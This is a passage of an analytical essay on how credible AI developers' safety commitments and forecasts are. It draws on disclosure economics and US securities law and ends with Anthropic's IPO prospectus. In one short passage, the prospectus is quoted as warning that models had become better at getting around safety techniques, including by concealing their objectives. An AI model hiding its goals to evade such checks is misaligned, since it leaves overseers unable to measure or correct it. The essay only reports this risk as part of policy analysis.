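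OpenAI's promise included a figure and a deadline, but outsiders had almost no way to check it. The company did not publish how much computing power it had secured, so nobody outside could work out what 20% of it was. It also set no yearly schedule, so it could provide the computing power evenly over the four years or all in the last few months before the July 2027 deadline. The promise is not yet due, but the team that was meant to use the computing power has been gone for most of the four years, and nobody outside can tell how much OpenAI has given to similar work since. If the company had reported the share every year, outsiders could have seen a shortfall long before the team broke up.

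xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a much simpler promise. As a signatory of the Seoul commitments, it was supposed to publish a safety framework by a summit in Paris in February 2025. It published a draft that month, which applied only to future models not yet in development, and said a revised version would follow within three months. The deadline of 10 May passed without any acknowledgement from the company, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out. The revised framework appeared in August.

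xAI's silence about the delay was worse than the delay itself, which at three months was not long for a policy document. The company could have given a new date in one sentence. Anthropic postponed Phase 1 of its security trial by more than three months, but it said so before the deadline.

### Studies of voluntary commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments and found an average of 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on that commitment.

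Those zeros probably make the companies' security look worse than it is, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret. The low score is better evidence that outsiders can't check this commitment than that companies ignored it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks for the Seoul commitments against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%.

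These numbers measure the quality of the written policies, not how faithfully companies follow them. The White House study comes closer to measuring compliance, but most of the commitments it covers have no deadline. Neither study can show how often developers meet the deadlines they set for themselves.

### Graded goals or firm promises?

Outsiders have learned more about Anthropic's safety work from its non-binding goals than from its promise to pause. In more than two years, the promise produced no result that anyone could grade. Readers learned from the goals within eight months that the company had postponed one project, finished another early and stopped a check it had planned to run.

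The roadmap, however, contains nothing about the decision the promise covered. It can help readers judge whether Anthropic is likely to build a better monitoring system, but not whether the company would stop training if that system didn't work. The second question matters more for anyone worried about a catastrophe. A record of completed projects is weak evidence about it, because most of those projects did not require Anthropic to give up much revenue or fall behind its rivals.

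Firm promises can also change what a company does. Anthropic credits its old policy with prompting it to develop the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had defined the relevant safety level, ASL-3, in some detail and could meet it at a reasonable cost. By contrast, in February 2026 it described its higher levels as "largely undefined", although it had committed in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A clear promise to do feasible work seems much more valuable than an ambitious promise of safeguards that nobody has designed.

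Developers tend to loosen even clear promises when keeping them becomes inconvenient. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and it extended the limit to six months. It argued, plausibly, that rushing tests makes them worse. In May 2025, the month it first turned on its ASL-3 protections, it amended a footnote so that the security standard excluded sophisticated insiders in general, rather than only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. A reader who knew only that Anthropic had met its ASL-3 standard would not know that the company had just narrowed it.

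Anthropic published both changes, along with the earlier versions of its policy, so anyone can still compare what it did with what it originally promised. This makes a rewritten promise fairly informative. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, was the fourth revision in less than five months. Most readers won't trace a firm promise through that many versions. Changes to the roadmap are easier to follow because they are recorded in a single log.

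Williams and Freund suggest a way to combine the two approaches. Anthropic could leave its safety goals non-binding but firmly commit to a minimum staff or budget for them. A research project may fail for unforeseeable reasons, but a company decides how many people work on it. If Anthropic published that number each year, outsiders could tell whether it missed a goal because the research was hard or because it had moved the researchers to something else.

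## When a company gains by telling the truth about its plans

If Anthropic published its safety staffing every year, its rivals, investors and regulators would read the numbers, and the company would have to consider how each might react.

Economists have studied this kind of problem since the early 1980s, mostly for sellers and company managers. Their models help identify which statements a self-interested company has reason to make honestly, but they are not evidence of how AI developers behave. That evidence is still limited to a small number of cases, most of which the companies graded themselves.

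### What a company can gain from a statement

The need to raise money pushes companies to overstate their plans, because investors pay more for a company when they expect its next model to be strong and arrive soon. This changes somewhat once a company sells shares to the public, because shareholders can then sue over a misleading forecast and the company's lawyers may prefer that it say nothing.

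Companies also have reason to exaggerate when hiring, because engineers want to work on the best model and safety researchers want an employer that takes safety seriously. OpenAI's promise to use 20% of its computing power for controlling very capable AI would have appealed to safety researchers, however much the company later provided.

A company's incentives are more complicated when it addresses rivals. To deter them, it may exaggerate its lead, hoping that a smaller competitor gives up or fails to find funding. If it wants to calm them, it has reason to play down its next model or make a planned delay sound longer. It may also say nothing because it decides that any statement would help them.

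A company that wants to avoid regulation gains by overstating its safeguards and understating the danger. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, model firms that disclose more under the threat of stricter rules, and find that they mostly disclose just enough to avoid those rules. This often works only if some firms disclose more than others, so each firm would prefer that another disclose more. But a company that favours regulation may gain by overstating the danger. Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay in an essay that also proposed legislation. The proposal doesn't make the delay less real, but readers can't assume that a developer always plays risks down.

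### When silence gives a company away

According to a well-known argument, sellers will reveal everything even if no law requires it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, but he can keep quiet or say something true but incomplete, such as "at least six". If the box held seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Buyers therefore conclude that the box holds exactly six, and if he says nothing, they conclude that it is empty. Since buyers won't pay for apples he doesn't mention, he reveals the full number.

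Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that only students above 3.8 reveal their grades. The silent students then average 2.9, so a student with 3.5 does better by revealing it. Once everyone above 2.9 has done so, the silent students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 want to reveal their grades too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a student with the lowest possible grade has nothing to gain by revealing it.

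If the same thing happened with AI plans, outsiders could assume that a developer that hadn't published a date for a safeguard either had not set one or had set a very late one. But the argument depends on several premises that fit plans badly.

| Premise | A box of apples | A planned AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The seller can't get away with lying | Buyers can count the apples | Nobody can check until later, and often not even then |
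| Disclosure costs nothing | A label is cheap | Rivals can use the information |
| Buyers know that the seller has the information | He packed the box | The company may not have decided or may not know |
| Buyers know what the seller wants them to believe | That there are more apples | This depends on the audience |
| Buyers ask themselves why the seller is silent | Grossman assumes they do | Specialists may, but many readers won't |

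### Why plans don't unravel

Grossman's argument covers only claims that are easy to check after the sale. He contrasts the number of oranges in a box with a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which isn't detailed enough to verify. "Our next model will be the most capable in the world" has the same problem. "Pretraining will start in January" is detailed enough, but it describes an event inside the company. Even someone who read the internal schedule would learn only what the company intended that day.

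Grossman suggests a partial remedy for cases where buyers can't inspect a product's quality. Buyers may not be able to judge how well a car is built, but they can tell when it breaks down. A seller who knows the car is good can promise free repairs at little cost, while a seller of bad cars can't afford to. A developer could similarly promise not to release a model until a certain safeguard is ready. The company would lose little by making this promise if it expects to finish the safeguard on time, and a lot if it doesn't. But this works only if outsiders can tell whether the safeguard is ready.

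#### When disclosure is costly

In Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, which Smith presents in simplified form, a company pays a fixed cost to disclose. Suppose companies' plans are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and disclosure costs 10. A company whose plan is worth 20 gets 20 − 10 = 10 if it discloses. If all companies below 20 stay silent, investors value a silent company at their average, which is also 10. So companies above 20 disclose and the others don't. If the cost is 30, the cut-off rises to 60, and at a cost of 50 or more no company discloses.

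The main drawback of disclosing a start date or a compute figure is probably that rivals could use it, so silence about these is weak evidence that the plan is bad. Disclosure may also do the most harm to the companies with the most impressive plans. Smith describes a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which good news can lead someone else to act in a way that harms the company. In some cases, companies in the model then disclose only middling news. A developer that says nothing about its next model might be hiding a disappointing one, or one so powerful that it would alarm regulators and spur on rivals.

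#### When the company may not know

Ronald Dye's 1985 model drops the assumption that outsiders know the company has the information. Some companies are silent because they have nothing to report, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from companies withholding bad news. Suppose plans are again worth between 0 and 100, and there is a 50% chance that a company knows nothing. Informed companies then stay silent if their plans are worth less than about 41. If the chance of knowing nothing is only 20%, the cut-off drops to about 31, because outsiders have more reason to suspect that a silent company is withholding bad news.

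This probably matters more for forecasts of danger than for dates. A company about to start a large training run must know roughly when the run will start, but it may have no idea whether the model will cross a capability threshold.

Even a company that discloses a lot can choose what to include. In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), full disclosure requires the buyer to be able to check the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." If the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact the seller mentioned. A reader could treat a company's forecasts the same way. A company that predicts its next model's scores on five tests probably expects no better results on the tests it left out.

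A company's silence can also be a good sign. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model companies that risk a lawsuit if they hide bad news. This risk makes them less likely to publish good news, because investors already take some comfort from hearing nothing. Outsiders could read an AI developer's silence this way only if the developer faced a similar penalty for hiding a delay or a dangerous test result.

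### Why a biased speaker has to be vague

Unravelling applies to speakers who can withhold the truth but can't lie. Statements about plans are often closer to what economists call cheap talk, in which the speaker can say anything without penalty and nobody can check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) provides the standard model.

Suppose the strength of a company's next model is a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows m, but its audience doesn't. The audience wants to act as if the model's strength were m, for example by investing the right amount. The company wants the audience to act as if it were m + b, where b is the company's bias. Let b be 0.05, so the company wants its model to seem only slightly stronger than it is.

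The company can't credibly announce an exact number. If the audience believed it, a company at 0.50 would say 0.55. If the audience learned to subtract 0.05, the company would say 0.60, and so on. The audience can, however, believe a rough description. With a bias of 0.05, at most three different messages are credible:

| Message | True value of m | What the audience assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "Modest" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
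| "Good" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Excellent" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A company at 0.40 would like the audience to assume 0.45. If it says "good", the audience assumes 0.30, which is 0.15 too low. If it says "excellent", the audience assumes 0.73, which is 0.28 too high. The company therefore tells the truth and says "good", because exaggerating would leave the audience's assumption further from 0.45.

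Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the cut-offs for this kind of example from the condition that a company exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two messages. A company at 0.47 wants the audience to assume 0.52, which is equally far from 0.30 and 0.73. For every boundary to meet this condition, each range must be 4b (here 0.2) wider than the one below it. If the lowest range has width w, three ranges have a total width of 3w + 0.6, which must equal 1, so w is 0.13. Four ranges would total 4w + 1.2, which is more than 1, so a fourth message is impossible.

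The company can credibly share more detail when its bias is smaller. With a bias of 0.01, it can choose among seven credible messages. If the bias is 0.25 or more, the audience learns nothing. Whatever the company's bias, the audience can also ignore everything it says, which leaves the company no reason to say anything informative.

In this model, only vague statements from a biased speaker are credible. Phrases such as "plausible" and "cannot rule out" are hard to grade for accuracy, but a precise figure might not have told readers more. If OpenAI had said in August 2026 that there was a 70% chance Astra had reached the Critical level, readers would have had to guess how far the company had adjusted the figure. But a vague statement isn't necessarily honest, because a company can choose a vague phrase either as the most precise claim that readers would believe or because nobody will be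 able to prove it wrong.

#### Good news about risk

The ranges are narrow at the bottom and wide at the top, so this company is most precise when its news is bad. The pattern reverses when the scale measures danger and the company wants to look lower on it than it is, as it may. If m is the true level of risk and the company wants the audience to assume m − 0.05, the cut-offs move to 0.53 and 0.87. The most reassuring message then covers 0 to 0.53, while the most alarming covers only 0.87 to 1. Readers therefore learn much more from a warning than from a reassurance when the company would rather look safe.

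#### More than one audience

The company in this example wants to look only a little better than it is. According to Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*, a company that always wants its audience to think more highly of it, however highly they already do, can't communicate anything about how good its news is, because it would always send the most flattering message. A developer that only wanted to raise as much money as possible would be in this position.

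A company's statements can be more credible when both investors and competitors hear them. Smith describes a 1994 model by Frank Gigler in which a company wants to sell shares and also has a competitor. If the company spoke only to investors, it would always claim that demand was strong, and if it spoke only to the competitor, it would always claim that demand was weak, so neither would believe it. But if both hear the same public statement, exaggerating demand raises the share price and also provokes the competitor to produce more. This gives the company a reason to limit its exaggeration, so rough statements about demand can be credible.

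AI developers often speak to investors and rivals at once, which may keep some of their public claims in check. This check is weaker when a company wants both audiences to believe the same thing, for example because it hopes that an exaggerated lead will attract investors and discourage rivals.

Lying may also carry risks, such as a lawsuit or objections from employees. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) discusses later models in which penalties for lying allow the audience to learn more. In some of these models, everyone exaggerates predictably, so the audience can correct for it and work out the exact truth. Readers of AI developers' forecasts would need a much longer record to know how much to correct.

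### When the company has to speak again

A company that will make more statements next year has something to lose by misleading people now. Stocken (2000), in *Credibility of Voluntary Disclosure*, models a manager who repeatedly tells an investor something that the investor can't verify at the time. A single statement would communicate nothing, but a manager who makes repeated statements is almost always honest if he is patient enough, a later accounting report is a good enough check on what he said, and the investor judges his record over a long enough period.

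A simpler model shows how patience and detection work together. Suppose a company gains G by misleading people today. With probability p, they find out and trust it less from then on, which costs it L in every later period. The company weighs the next period at δ, so if δ is 0.9, a loss next period counts for 90% of the same loss today. The later losses add up to δL + δ²L + δ³L and so on, which equals δL/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays when

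pδL/(1 − δ) ≥ G

Suppose a company gains 10 once by making a false statement (G = 10) and, if caught, loses 2 in every later period (L = 2). If the chance of detection is 50%, the company stays honest only if δ, the weight it gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is at least about 0.91. If detection is certain, about 0.83 is enough, so better checking can keep a less patient company honest.

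In AI, retrospective reports have to take the place of Stocken's accounting report. They do this badly if the original statement was too vague to grade, or if the company itself decides whether it came true. Both problems lower p. Delay also weakens the incentive to be honest. If δ is 0.9 and detection is certain, a company gains by being honest if the loss of trust begins within six periods, but not if it takes seven. A company therefore risks less by exaggerating what it will do in three years than what it will do next month.

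The length of the record matters because readers can't tell a misleading company from an unlucky one by only a few results. If they punish every missed date anyway, honest companies will stop giving dates.

### If the company expects one decisive race

All of this assumes the company expects to need its credibility later. Some people at AI companies think the first developer to automate AI research could gain a lead that nobody else can close. For a company that believes this, δ has to account for the chance that the race will be over before the next period.

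Suppose a company would give the next period 0.97 times the weight of the current one if business continued as usual, but thinks there is a 10% chance in each period that the race will end and its reputation will stop mattering. Its δ is then 0.97 × 0.9, or about 0.87. At that value, the company gains by telling the truth if a lie is certain to be detected, but not if the chance of detection is 50%. If the chance that the race ends rises to 15%, δ drops to about 0.82, and the company doesn't gain by telling the truth even if detection is certain.

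In a decisive race, a company may also gain much more by misleading people. If G is 100 instead of 10, δ has to be at least 0.98 even when detection is certain.

If everyone knew exactly when the race would end, the company would have nothing to lose by misleading people in the last period, so nobody would believe it then. It would therefore have no credibility to protect in the period before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier period. But nobody knows the date, so the company still has some reason to be honest.

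Credibility could also become more valuable near the end of the race. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down has to convince them that it will slow down too, and they won't believe it if it has a reputation for exaggerating. This should give companies a reason to be honest if they want a coordinated slowdown, as Amodei and Pachocki say they do, but not if they want to win outright.

A company in a race may still tell the truth. Many people dislike lying even when they would gain from it, and employees may refuse to go along with it. But the threat of a bad reputation deters lying least when the company thinks the stakes are highest. Checks that can catch a false statement before anyone acts on it, such as those by embedded evaluators, are more useful in that situation because they reduce what the company can gain by lying.

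### Rivals and secrets

The most serious objection to announcing plans is that the information helps rivals. *Proprietary and nonproprietary disclosures* defines information as proprietary if disclosing it reduces the company's future cash flows. A planned start date or an unusual training method could easily qualify.

Smith explains that rivals tend to produce less when a company announces an advantage that only it has, such as a technology they lack. They tend to produce more when the news is good for the whole industry, such as strong demand. An AI developer's plan can contain both kinds of news. A huge chip order could discourage a rival that can't afford one, while also suggesting that very large training runs are still worthwhile.

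A rival that is slightly behind may speed up when it hears that the leader is about to start a new training run, perhaps by cutting safety tests. In that case disclosure would harm the public as well as the company. But rivals also speed up because of rumours. If they fear that a competitor is about to start a run, an honest statement that it will not start until later may calm them. Disclosure is therefore more likely to speed up the race when the truth is more alarming than what rivals already believe.

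Promising a release date can also put pressure on a company to meet it. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), repeat earlier advice that developers should plan for possible pauses and avoid promising particular release dates. Making the date conditional, for example on passing certain tests, avoids most of this problem.

#### Delay

A company could write down its plan before a training run and publish it six months after the run ends. Rivals would learn little they could still use, and outsiders could compare the plan with what happened. To prove that it hadn't changed the text, the company could start by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the document. It would also have to say how many plans it had written. Otherwise it could prepare several contradictory plans and publish only the one that came true.

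Delayed publication does not help people who need time to prepare, such as testers or hospitals. It would work better for compute figures than for warnings about dangerous abilities.

#### Aggregation

Companies could give ranges instead of exact figures, or send their figures to an industry body that publishes only the total. With very few companies, though, each can work out a lot about the others from the total. If three developers plan to use a total of 9 × 10²⁶ operations, one that plans to use 2 × 10²⁶ knows that the other two together plan to use 7 × 10²⁶. A total can help others prepare, but they can't tell from it which company broke its word, so no single company can build a reputation this way.

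#### Confidential recipients

A company could also give the full plan to an auditor or a government and publish a shorter version. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) proposes something similar for safety research. Developers would publish the results and most of the code from research done with a certain share of their computing power. Auditors would see the complete records and decide whether researchers could withhold more. The proposal relies on published research helping competitors, which would discourage companies from using that computing power to make their models more capable. Companies are reluctant to publish their training plans because those would help competitors too.

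Alaga and Schuett suggest that an auditor who works for several developers could warn all of them if one developer finds a dangerous ability in its model. They think using a third party could ease some concerns about antitrust law, which limits what competitors can tell one another. The same auditor could hold the developers' training plans and announce only whether each company followed its plan.

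Confidential disclosure to an auditor or regulator probably meets a company's need for secrecy better than delaying or aggregating public disclosures does, but it removes the restraint that a mixed public audience can provide. The company may play down the danger to avoid new rules, and no investor or rival will hear the claim and react. The auditor or regulator therefore needs access to the company's internal schedules and test results, as well as its summary of them.

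## Company forecasts and securities law

US law has detailed rules about who can sue when a public company's forecast turns out wrong. These rules have applied to Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, since it listed its shares in November 2026. They protect investors who lose money, but not a hospital or testing institute that relied on the same forecast.

### The 1995 safe harbor

In the early 1990s, shareholders often sued when a company missed a forecast and its share price fell. Managers complained that it was safest to forecast nothing. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which created a safe harbor, a rule that shields honest forecasts from liability when they turn out wrong. The rule covers financial projections and management's plans for future operations and products, so it would cover a statement such as "we will start pretraining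 our next model in January."

A company can get a shareholder's suit over a forecast dismissed in either of two ways. It can label the statement as forward-looking and add "meaningful cautionary statements" about the important factors that could make results differ. Even without a warning, the suit fails unless the shareholder can show that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading.

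Several federal appeals courts have held that one route to protection is enough. Read literally, these rulings let a manager who knows a forecast is false escape liability by attaching a good enough warning. Courts have made this harder by examining the warnings closely. In a 2015 case about Harman, a maker of car audio and navigation systems, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a warning is not meaningful if it misleads investors about what has already happened.

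The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can still bring a case. It also covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. Google can use it, but OpenAI probably can't yet. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027.

Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), a company's first sale of shares to the public, from its legal protection for forecasts. Buyers in an IPO have little record of past forecasts to go by, and the company has an unusually strong reason to exaggerate. If the registration statement it files with the SEC before the sale contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Forecasts in an IPO still have some protection, because judges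 had already developed a rule that specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast. In a well-known 1993 case, investors in bonds for Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino lost their suit because the prospectus had warned at length that the casino might not earn enough to repay them.

### A training run that doesn't start in January

Suppose the chief executive of a listed AI developer tells investors in October that the company will start pretraining its next model in January. In February the company admits that the run is delayed, its shares fall by 15%, and shareholders sue. The run starts in April. Under the main antifraud rule, the shareholders have to show that the statement was misleading about something important to investors, that the speaker was at fault, and that the falsehood caused their loss. The table shows how the result could change with the facts.

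| Facts | Likely result |
|---|---|
| She believed the date, and a supplier then delivered the chips late | Protected, even if she gave no warning |
| She doubted the date, but the company warned that the supplier had already missed two deliveries | Probably protected, because the warning described the real risk |
| She knew that the run could not start before April, and the company warned only that "plans may change" | Not protected |
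| She added that the chips were already installed, which was false | The claim about the chips is not a forecast, so it has no protection |
| The company put the date in its IPO prospectus | No safe harbor, though specific warnings may still help the company |
| She believed the date in October, learned in December that it was wrong, and said nothing until February | Depends on whether the court recognizes a duty to update |

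A company can forecast the wrong date for a planned system every year without breaking the law or owing damages, provided that its chief executive sincerely believed each date. A company that has never lost a securities suit may therefore have a poor record of accuracy.

### The duty to update

Lawyers distinguish a duty to correct from a duty to update. A duty to correct arises when a company discovers that one of its statements was wrong when made. A duty to update would arise when later events made a once-true statement misleading. Congress wrote that the safe harbor itself creates no duty to update, but it did not decide whether other law does, and the appeals courts disagree with each other on that question.

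The Seventh Circuit rejected a duty to update earlier statements in a 1995 case about the engine maker Cummins. The Third Circuit accepts a narrow version of the duty. In 1997 it let shareholders sue Quaker Oats, which had published a guideline for how much debt it would carry and then negotiated to buy the drinks company Snapple, which would push its debt far above that level. The same year, it held that an ordinary earnings forecast carries no such duty.

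A January start date for the company's most important project looks a bit more like Quaker's debt guideline than a routine earnings forecast, but a court could easily disagree. The company also can't claim an honest mistake if its chief executive repeats the January date in December, because she would be making a new statement that she knows is false. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to stop mentioning the date, although a correction would serve readers better.

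Listed companies must report certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor, to the SEC within four business days, but a delayed training run is not one of those events.

### Apple's delayed Siri features

In June 2024 Apple showed a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could draw on a user's personal information and act inside apps. It then advertised these features with the iPhone 16. In March 2025 the company said the features would take longer than it had thought and that it expected to release them "in the coming year".

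Customers and shareholders both sued Apple. The customers' suits, which began in March 2025, alleged false advertising. The safe harbor does not apply to those claims because it covers only suits under securities law. Courts judge advertising claims mainly by what an ordinary buyer would have understood, so it matters less whether Apple's executives believed their timetable.

The shareholders, who sued in June 2025, alleged that Apple had no working prototype when it announced the features in June 2024 and could not reasonably have expected to have them ready for the iPhone 16. Apple's executives have denied that the demonstration was fake and said that it showed working software. If the shareholders could prove that Apple implied it had a prototype when it did not, the safe harbor wouldn't cover that statement, because it would be a false statement about the present rather than a forecast.

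AI developers' forecasts often contain similar claims about the present. For example, "Our safeguards will be ready by March" may imply that someone has started building them. Readers can test a forecast early by asking about the work that should already exist.

### How accurate managers' forecasts are

*Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used ten years of surveys in which finance executives predicted the return of the US stock market. Each executive gave a low figure and a high figure, estimating a 10% chance that the return would fall below the low one and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. The actual return should therefore have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts.

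If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the executives' forecasts, the executives would have needed ranges about 2.7 times as wide to match their stated confidence. If a developer with the same bias was 80% sure it would start a run within a particular ten-day window, it should have given a window of nearly four weeks.

There are two reasons not to apply that correction literally. Executives surveyed in the same quarter were all trying to predict the same market return, so the 13,300 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, and the 2008 crash heavily influences the results. Executives also have no control over the stock market, while a developer has considerable control over its own start dates. But the executives who were most overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their own companies too.

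Managers may also bias a forecast on purpose. Rogers and Stocken (2005), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, compared managers' earnings forecasts with the earnings their companies later reported. They looked at several motives for bias, including insiders' share trades and financial distress. They also looked at how hard each company's earnings were to predict, since bias is easier to detect when earnings are predictable. They found that managers' willingness to misrepresent what they knew depended on how easily investors could detect it. Investors seemed to allow for predictable bias in good news, but not in bad news.

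Nobody has run a comparable study of AI developers, and there are too few graded forecasts to attempt one. But the finding supports the economists' prediction that companies exaggerate more when readers are less likely to catch them.

A good record seems to make forecasts more credible. *Prior Forecasting Accuracy and Investor Reaction to Management Earnings Forecasts* (Hutton and Stocken, 2021) found that share prices respond more strongly to a company's forecast when its earlier ones were accurate. A company that forecasts its earnings every quarter can build a record of twenty forecasts in five years, each in dollars per share and each comparable with an audited figure. But an AI developer that trains one major model a year would need twenty years to build an equally long record of forecasting when training will start.

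Legal protection may also lead companies to forecast more. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies issued more earnings and sales forecasts after the 1995 Act. A boom in technology shares began around the same time, so the Act may not be the only cause of the increase.

### Audited results and how they fail

Investors trust a company's results more than its forecasts partly because an outside auditor has checked the results. The auditor can look at bank records, count inventory and write to customers. If it does this badly, it can be sued or lose its licence.

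Audits are far from perfect. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had reported as cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years. In 2023, inspectors from the US audit regulator found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The accounts in those cases may still have been correct, and the inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskier audits.

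In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected, and that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year. They studied clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. These companies had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, so the study compared the fraud that came to light at them with the fraud found elsewhere.

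Managers can also adjust their reported results to bring them closer to the forecast. Kasznik (1999) found that managers who had forecast too high tended to use accounting choices to raise reported earnings. An AI developer has more room to do this because it usually judges its own results by its own definitions. It has no equivalent of accounting standards, and usually no auditor who has to sign the result.

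### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, includes the first public version of the company's prospectus. On the cover, Anthropic warns that the information "is not complete and may be changed" and that the SEC has not passed judgment on its accuracy. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, according to Anthropic (2026), and a court would judge whether the document was misleading as of that date. When the offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion.

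#### What Anthropic told investors about future models

Most of what Anthropic wrote about its future models concerned what might go wrong. It warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also said applying its safety policy regularly requires judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it could not guarantee it would correctly identify the capabilities it should restrict.

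In a more specific warning, Anthropic wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Every risk forecast the company publishes depends on these measurements, so such a decline could make the forecasts less reliable.

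Readers disagreed about how frank these warnings were. Nolan called them perhaps the wildest that any company has made while going public. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger quite a lot. Both descriptions can be fair. Few companies tell investors that their technology could pose "existential risks to humanity", but "could" is a mild word given that Amodei, as Nolan also notes, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

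#### The delay

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's October filing listed its training delay of more than a month among the risk factors, next to a warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Investors could therefore have learned of the delay more than three weeks before they could buy shares. On 19 November, the day trading began, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) attributed the same disclosure to the prospectus, without specifying which version.

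Tech Trenches takes this to be the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November. That is likely but unconfirmed. The lack of dates in the October filing is not evidence of anything improper. Anthropic may not have settled on January by 18 November, and a company can describe a risk honestly without telling investors its planned dates.

The prospectus also makes the delay more believable than Amodei's essay alone does. A company is liable for an important falsehood in a registration statement even if the mistake was innocent, and shareholders who sue can demand internal documents. For this reason Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scornful about the delay, accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus is weaker evidence of how long the delay lasted, because "more than a month" would be true of five weeks or five months.

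Investors had good reason to care about the timing. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of six months. The effect on revenue may be smaller than this suggests, because the company can keep improving its existing models with post-training.

The shares still opened 8% higher on 30 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic retrasa el lanzamiento de su próximo modelo* (2026). Tech Trenches points out that funds tracking the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. Whatever the cause, a shareholder whose shares have gone up has no loss to sue over. If a developer cancelled a safety project and its shares rose because investors expected faster releases, securities law would do little for the people the project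 was meant to protect.

#### Slowing down alone

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will not undertake a general slowdown in AI development unless the whole industry takes part. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Yet Anthropic had already delayed a training run on its own, and disclosed this in the same prospectus. The delay is compatible with the business plan, since a company can postpone one run to improve its security without agreeing to develop AI more slowly in general. But a reader who noticed only the business plan would have expected no delays, and one who noticed only the delay might have expected too many.

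Anthropic's public shareholders will have little control over the company. A company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects a majority of the directors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target, but outsiders can't test this until the company misses one.

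#### After the listing

Anthropic can now use the safe harbor for statements that are not part of its IPO. The safe harbor probably covers Amodei's statement that the company plans to start pretraining in January. If the run starts in March, shareholders would have to prove that he knew in November that the January date was false. He had also already written that the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

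The rules on offerings may also have affected what Anthropic said earlier. In October, the company declined to answer a columnist's questions about its prospectus, citing the "quiet period" rules that restrict what companies say during an IPO, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Anthropic gave a start month ten days after the offering closed, as one would expect if the law discourages precise forecasts during an IPO but tolerates them afterwards. However, Anthropic may simply have finished its plans in late November.

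### Do warnings tell readers anything?

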